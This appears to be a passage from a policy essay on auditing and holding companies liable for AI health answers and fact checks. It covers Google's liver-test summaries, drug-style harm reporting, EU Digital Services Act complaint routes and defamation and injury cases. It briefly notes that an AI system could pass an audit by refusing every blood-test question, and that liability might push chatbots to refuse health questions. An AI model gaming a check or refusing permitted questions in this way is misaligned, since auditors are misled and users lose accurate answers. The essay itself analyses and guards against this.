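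Companies that run their own checkers control both the verdict and how it appears, so they can't send a complainant back and forth as Meta and Lead Stories did. They still need an appeal route that ends with someone who took no part in the original verdict. An auditor should also test the messages readers see, because the screen can show a wrong rating even when the company's database holds the correct one.

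### Google's liver-test summaries

In January 2026 The Guardian reported that Google's AI Overviews gave misleading answers about liver blood tests. The summaries listed normal ranges but barely explained how these vary with factors such as age and sex. Someone with serious liver disease could therefore have mistaken a worrying result for a normal one and skipped a follow-up appointment. Google said its clinicians had found that, in many cases, the information the newspaper sent was not inaccurate.

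Google then stopped showing AI Overviews for two of the searches, which asked for the normal range for "liver blood tests" and "liver function tests". The Guardian reported in a second story that slightly different searches, such as "lft reference range", still produced AI Overviews. Hours after that story, TechCrunch tried the reworded searches and got no AI Overviews, but Google still offered to answer the same questions in its AI Mode.

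Removing a summary for one search doesn't fix the error, which was to give a range without saying who it applies to. The same error could occur with kidney, thyroid or hormone tests. Restricting answers to vetted sources, as DeVerna and colleagues recommend for health questions, might not prevent it, because a hospital's website can give a range that is right for its own laboratory but not for the reader's. To prevent this kind of error, Google would have to make the system ask for the missing details, or tell readers to use the range printed on their own results.

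An auditor can test such a repair with questions the company hasn't seen, including rewordings and similar questions about other blood tests. If the error appears in none of 60 independent questions, the auditor can be 95% confident that it affects fewer than 5% of questions of that kind. The auditor should also count the accurate summaries that have disappeared, since a company could pass by refusing to answer any question about blood tests.

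Withdrawing a summary also doesn't help people who have already read it. Google could have shown a correction to signed-in users who had made those searches, although some might dislike being reminded that Google keeps a record of their health questions.

### Reporting AI harm like a drug side effect

Drug regulators find dangers by collecting reports of suspected harm, which is more systematic than waiting for a newspaper to investigate. Doctors, patients and manufacturers send in these reports without having to prove that the drug caused the harm. Each report needs an identifiable patient, a reporter, a suspected drug and a reaction. Regulators combine the reports and look for reactions that come up unusually often with one drug.

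Suppose a regulator has 1,000 reports about a new drug, of which 30 (3%) mention liver failure, and 100,000 reports about other drugs, of which 500 (0.5%) do. Liver failure is then six times as common in reports about the new drug. This gives investigators a reason to look into the drug, but it doesn't prove that the drug caused the liver failure, since its patients may already have had liver disease.

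DeVerna and colleagues propose a similar scheme for AI health answers. A user would obtain a record of a harmful conversation and show it to a clinician, someone would then report it, and investigators would look for patterns across such reports. Companies would also have to disclose worrying exchanges they had flagged internally. Users in the EU already have part of the access they would need, because data protection law entitles them to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them.

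A useful report would need to include the product, the date, the exact question and answer, what the person did next and what happened to them. In the bromide case, the doctors knew what the patient did and what happened afterward, but they didn't have ChatGPT's answer. If a hundred similar reports had included the answers, investigators could have seen whether ChatGPT often suggested bromide when it should have asked what the user wanted it for.

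The main weakness of drug reporting is that most harm is never reported. In a 2006 review of 37 studies, Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir found a median under-reporting rate of 94%, with the middle half of the studies ranging from 82% to 98%. Three reports could therefore represent about 50 cases at the median rate, but anywhere from 17 to 150 across that range. People are also more likely to report a reaction after hearing about it on the news.

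Under-reporting would probably be worse for AI than for drugs. A patient usually knows which pills they took, and doctors routinely ask about them, but few people would think to mention a chatbot answer they read three months ago. Doctors could reduce the problem by asking patients with an unexplained illness whether they followed advice from an AI. Even then, reports would be more useful for finding errors nobody had thought to test for than for estimating how often a checker is wrong.

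DeVerna and colleagues also warn that a company reporting on itself decides what counts as harm. Drug companies have the same conflict of interest, but the law limits their discretion. In the United States, for example, a manufacturer has 15 days to report a reaction that is serious and unexpected. An AI reporting scheme without definitions, deadlines and inspections would rely on companies to volunteer evidence against themselves.

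### Complaints under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act gives people several ways to challenge a platform, but its drafters were thinking about the removal of posts, not mistakes by fact checkers.

| Route | Who can use it | Use against a wrong health verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Report illegal content to the platform | Anyone | Limited, because most false medical claims are legal |
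| Complain to the platform about its decision | Someone whose post it removed or made less visible, or whose report it rejected | Only if the verdict led to a restriction on a post, or the platform rejected a report |
| Go to a certified dispute body | The same people | The same, and the decision doesn't bind the platform |
| Complain to the national regulator | Any user of the service | Possible if the platform seems to have broken the Act |
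| Sue for compensation | A user who suffered a loss | Only if a breach of the Act caused the loss |

Internal complaints are free, and users have at least six months to make one. Qualified staff must supervise the decision, so the platform can't leave it entirely to software. A dispute body normally has 90 days to decide.

These rules would help a publisher in the BMJ's position if the platform had made its article harder to find. They would probably not help if the platform had only added a label, because the Act's examples of restricting a post are removing it, blocking access to it and demoting it. Someone who believed a wrong answer from Grok has even weaker grounds for a complaint, since X hasn't restricted anything they posted. The complaint and dispute rules don't cover ChatGPT's search function, because they apply to online platforms and not search engines.

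A complaint to the regulator is more promising when errors form a pattern. If clinicians found that a reply bot repeatedly told people to stop taking their medicines, a user could submit the evidence and argue that the platform had failed to address a systemic risk. The yearly audit could then examine the same failure. But the regulator wouldn't have to rule on any particular verdict for that user, or notify anyone else who had received one of the bot's verdicts.

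### Who is liable when an AI statement is false?

The clearest rulings so far concern damage to reputations. In May 2026 a Munich court ordered Google to stop repeating false claims that AI Overviews had made about certain publishers. DeVerna and colleagues explain that the court treated the summaries as Google's own statements because the software evaluates sources and combines them into something new. The court also rejected the argument that telling users to check the results frees Google from responsibility. The ruling is preliminary and contested.

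Another German court, the Hamburg Regional Court, had already issued an interim order against xAI in September 2025, after the company's reply bot, Grok, falsely claimed on X that the campaign group Campact received taxpayers' money. The court held xAI responsible for what its bot had posted.

OpenAI won a similar case in the United States. ChatGPT had given a journalist the false answer that Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled against Walters in May 2025, partly because ChatGPT carried warnings about mistakes and the journalist hadn't believed the answer. The Munich court gave such warnings much less weight. It is still unclear whether Section 230, the American law that protects platforms from liability for what users post, covers a chatbot's answers.

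Unlike someone whose reputation has suffered, a misled patient has to show that they relied on the answer and that it injured them. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia accepted a claim based on reliance and ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The passenger had a screenshot, and his loss was easy to calculate. Medical cases will be harder, but some have begun. DeVerna and colleagues cite a New York Times report from July 2026 on a lawsuit claiming that ChatGPT led to a man's near-fatal health crisis.

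In Europe, one obstacle to product liability claims is a 2021 judgment about health advice in a newspaper. The Austrian paper had advised readers to treat rheumatic pain by leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that a newspaper containing wrong health advice isn't a defective product. The EU's revised product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, count software as a product but still exclude information. A court will have to decide whether a chatbot's wrong answer is a fault in the software or just wrong information, like the newspaper's.

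DeVerna and colleagues recommend that American lawmakers remove Section 230 protection for harmful AI health content and extend malpractice liability from physicians to chatbots that give medical guidance. This would give companies a strong reason to prevent dangerous errors and let injured people seek compensation from them. However, companies might respond by refusing health questions or by rejecting every doubtful claim, which would increase false alarms. Courts could reduce that risk by holding companies liable for wrongly dismissing true warnings as well as for endorsing false cures.

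Malpractice law compares a doctor's advice with what a competent doctor would have said, and an audit could provide a similar comparison for a checker. It could also show that a company knew about a class of dangerous errors before someone was hurt. Such evidence would help injured patients, but it also gives companies a reason not to commission audits. If the law required audits, companies could no longer avoid this evidence by choosing not to audit.
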